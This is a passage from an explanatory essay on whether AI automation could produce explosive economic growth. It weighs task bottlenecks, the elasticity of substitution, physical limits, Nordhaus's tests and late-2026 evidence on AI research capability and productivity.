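Most work is more flexible than this, because doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, q, which is zero in the laboratory. If people still do a share f of the tasks and AI does unlimited amounts of the rest, output rises by a factor of

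(1/f)^(1/(1−q))

for any q below one.

| Share of tasks left to people | q = 0 | q = 1/3 | q = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 25% | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 10% | 10 | 32 | 100 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the United States. If the elasticity is one-half and people still do a tenth of tasks, output rises 100-fold, enough for 17 years of growth at 30%. If it is one-third and people still do a quarter of tasks, output rises eightfold, and the rise would have to happen within eight years to count as explosive. They accept that growth might not be explosive in this second case. The estimates they cite cover capital and labour as a whole, and substitution between particular tasks could be harder.

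Charles Jones, Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones built this kind of bottleneck into a model of AI. In their model, essential tasks that improve slowly can limit growth even when machines do nearly everything. Automating a fixed set of tasks boosts growth only temporarily, so a lasting boost requires AI to keep taking over a share of the tasks that remain. If q is one-half and there is unlimited AI for the automated tasks, the share of tasks left to people would have to fall by about 12% a year for output to grow by 30% a year.

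The same arithmetic implies that the largest gains come last. Suppose AI takes over one percentage point of the original tasks every year, again with q at one-half. Output grows by about 2% in the first year, 4% when half the tasks remain, and 23% when a tenth remain. Growth passes 30% only when people do about 8% of the tasks. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) gives the example of an aircraft, where going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot and removing the last pilot raises it without limit.

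Full automation would therefore be very different from almost full automation, and the dispute is about whether machines will ever take over the last human tasks. People may always want a human carer or judge. Innovation also creates new tasks, and people may be better than machines at many of them. Davidson replies that firms could reorganise work to avoid the tasks they cannot automate. Nordhaus thinks superintelligent machines would automate tasks faster than new ones appeared, though he calls this highly speculative.

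### Experiments, energy and materials

Even AI that can do every task would have to wait for some experiments to finish. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), research would speed up most in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, where much of the work can be done by reasoning or simulation. Drug development and particle physics would speed up less, because their experiments are slow or expensive.

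Ten thousand AI systems may not be able to do as much research in one hour as one system does in ten thousand hours, because later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives this as a reason to expect a slower start than simple models imply.

Ord argues that if each cycle of the feedback loop takes at least a month, infinitely many cycles would take forever, however much each one adds. Ord finds that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent economics-inspired models suggest. This weakens literal predictions of a singularity more than predictions of very fast growth.

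Physical resources also limit growth, but the limit may be distant. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the Earth receives about 1,000 times as much energy from sunlight as people use. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of its 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If output needed built-up land in fixed proportion, it could still grow 67-fold, which would take 16 years at 30% annual growth. But that would require building on all farmland and forest. If only a tenth of habitable land were available, output would reach the limit after about seven years.

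Better technology can also reduce the need for resources. Nordhaus notes that an early computer, the ENIAC, used about 10 trillion times as much energy per calculation as a modern desktop. Computing is an unusually favourable example, because the resources needed for a house or a meal cannot be cut on a comparable scale.

The time it takes to build factories may limit growth sooner. For the capital stock to grow by 30% a year, firms would have to build mines, power stations and chip plants about three times as fast as China did during its boom. Erdil and Besiroglu think that AI could help with the construction, and that delays would prevent explosive growth only if investment adjusted much more slowly than the rest of the economy grew.

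Governments could also restrict AI. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers defeated the bans, and Parliament eventually repealed them. Erdil and Besiroglu take this as a sign that restrictions on very profitable technology rarely last. But AI depends, at least for now, on large data centres, which are harder to hide than blueprints.

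They judge each of these obstacles unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but put the chance of it by 2100 at about 50%. These judgements are compatible because small risks add up. If there were five independent obstacles with a 15% chance each, the chance that none of them applied would be 44%. Several of the actual obstacles depend on the same elasticity, so they are not independent, and the chance of avoiding them all would be higher. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) calls this review and Davidson's report useful thought experiments with limited methods. That is a fair description of the probabilities, which are personal judgements only partly based on the equations.

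### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus, a Yale economist, looked for early signs of a singularity in US data. In his model, firms can use computers and software, which he calls information capital, in place of workers. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above one, information capital gradually takes over production. It then produces more of itself, and growth accelerates. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth becomes enormous after about 70 years. As Hanson points out in *Failed Singularity Model*, this happens even though the rate of innovation never changes.

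Nordhaus derived six signs to look for, and defined a singularity as growth above 20% a year.

| Sign | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above one) | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Weakly positive |
| Capital is rising faster and faster relative to output | Negative |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Weakly positive |
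| Productivity is surging in other industries because statistics miss gains in computing | Negative |

Even if the two positive trends continue, a singularity would be about a century away. In the simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of income. Capital's share had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, and at that rate it would reach 80% around 2100.

The tests are good evidence that no explosion was under way when Nordhaus collected his data, most of which end between 2012 and 2015. The projected dates are less useful, because Nordhaus extended the trends at a steady pace, while his own model predicts that change will speed up. A breakthrough in AI could also raise the elasticity, which the model holds constant.

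### The evidence in late 2026

AI now does research that few people could do. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open questions in mathematics. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, which is about a century of continuous work by a single agent. At least in mathematics, then, economic output can already buy research labor, and a company with enough computers could use a century of it within four days.

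AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. The evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time.

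None of this is visible yet in overall productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen 2.1% in a year, at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

One reason may be that as some stages of research become easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing. Codreanu and colleagues reach this conclusion in *AI in Science* (September 2026), after surveying 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only about 25% said it had shrunk. The same shift happens in the laboratory example, and it has begun even though AI is far from doing all the design.

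Low productivity growth does not show that the bottlenecks will last, because the early stages of rapid automation look much like a permanently modest effect. With q at one-half, completely automating 2% of all tasks raises output by only 4%. The supply of AI labour could also become important very suddenly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that it is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour. If human labour grows by 4% a year, AI labour multiplies by 21 each year, and could go from 1% of human labour to more than four times human labour within two years.

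Nordhaus's measure of capital's share of income may give an earlier warning than productivity. According to the International Business Times (December 2026), pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, which puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Nordhaus's model predicts a fall in this direction. But the remaining 50.4% includes taxes and the earnings of the self-employed as well as profits, and it is still far from 80%.

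Forecasts of when AI will arrive have moved much earlier. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil, who was on the more cautious side, gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Davidson had given only a 45% chance of a virtual worker by 2080. Raising that to 90%, with the rest of his reasoning unchanged, would put the chance of explosive growth this century above half. It would not show whether his 60% estimate is right, because that depends on the bottlenecks.

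### Replacing lost researchers

AI could make up for a shrinking population without causing an explosion in growth. In Jones's model, total research effort has to grow by 3% a year for incomes to rise by 1% a year. If population falls by 1% a year, AI therefore has to add about 4% a year to research effort. The supply of AI labour is growing many times faster than that.

The bottlenecks in research still matter because people may still have to do some of the work. If AI does half of all research tasks and q is one-half, effective research effort rises fourfold, enough to offset about 140 years of population decline at 1% a year. But if AI then takes over no more tasks, income still has a ceiling. In the worked example from Jones's model, that ceiling rises from 1.59 to 2.35 times the starting income.

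Partial automation would delay stagnation for a long time, and continuing automation could prevent it. Both are easier to achieve than explosive growth, which requires machines to take over most physical work as well as research.

### How much depends on ancient history

Forecasts that extrapolate from the long record, such as Roodman's date of 2047, hold only if the near future follows the same law as the distant past. Davidson built an alternative that gives more weight to recent data. He divided the GWP series into periods in which output rose 1.6-fold and recorded how the growth rate changed from each period to the next. His model starts from the current growth rate and multiplies it by changes drawn at random from that record, with recent changes more likely to be drawn. The median date for growth to reach 30% is 2093, compared with 2043 in Roodman's model, and there is a 15% chance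 that growth never reaches that rate. Both models still assume that the process behind past acceleration continues.

The argument from AI does not assume that growth accelerated smoothly through history. The equation Y = A·K does not depend on how ancient economies grew, and the figure of 0.32 comes from US research since the 1930s. Erdil and Besiroglu say they would still find the argument persuasive if their theory explained economic history badly. Full automation would raise growth for the same reasons even if growth never accelerated before 1500, or did so only in steps. Hanson's next growth mode, for example, does not require smooth acceleration.

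Growth has risen greatly since 1500, which makes the prediction less strange. But the figures for earlier periods only weakly support the idea of a feedback loop between population and invention, and they cannot help answer the questions that now matter most, such as how well robots will do physical work and how many tasks people will keep.

The case for explosive growth therefore rests mainly on present technology and on modern estimates of how research and production respond to more labour. For a future without AI that can replace workers, Davidson largely shared Jones's pessimism and gave a 65% chance that growth in income per person would fall to or below the bottom of its recent range.
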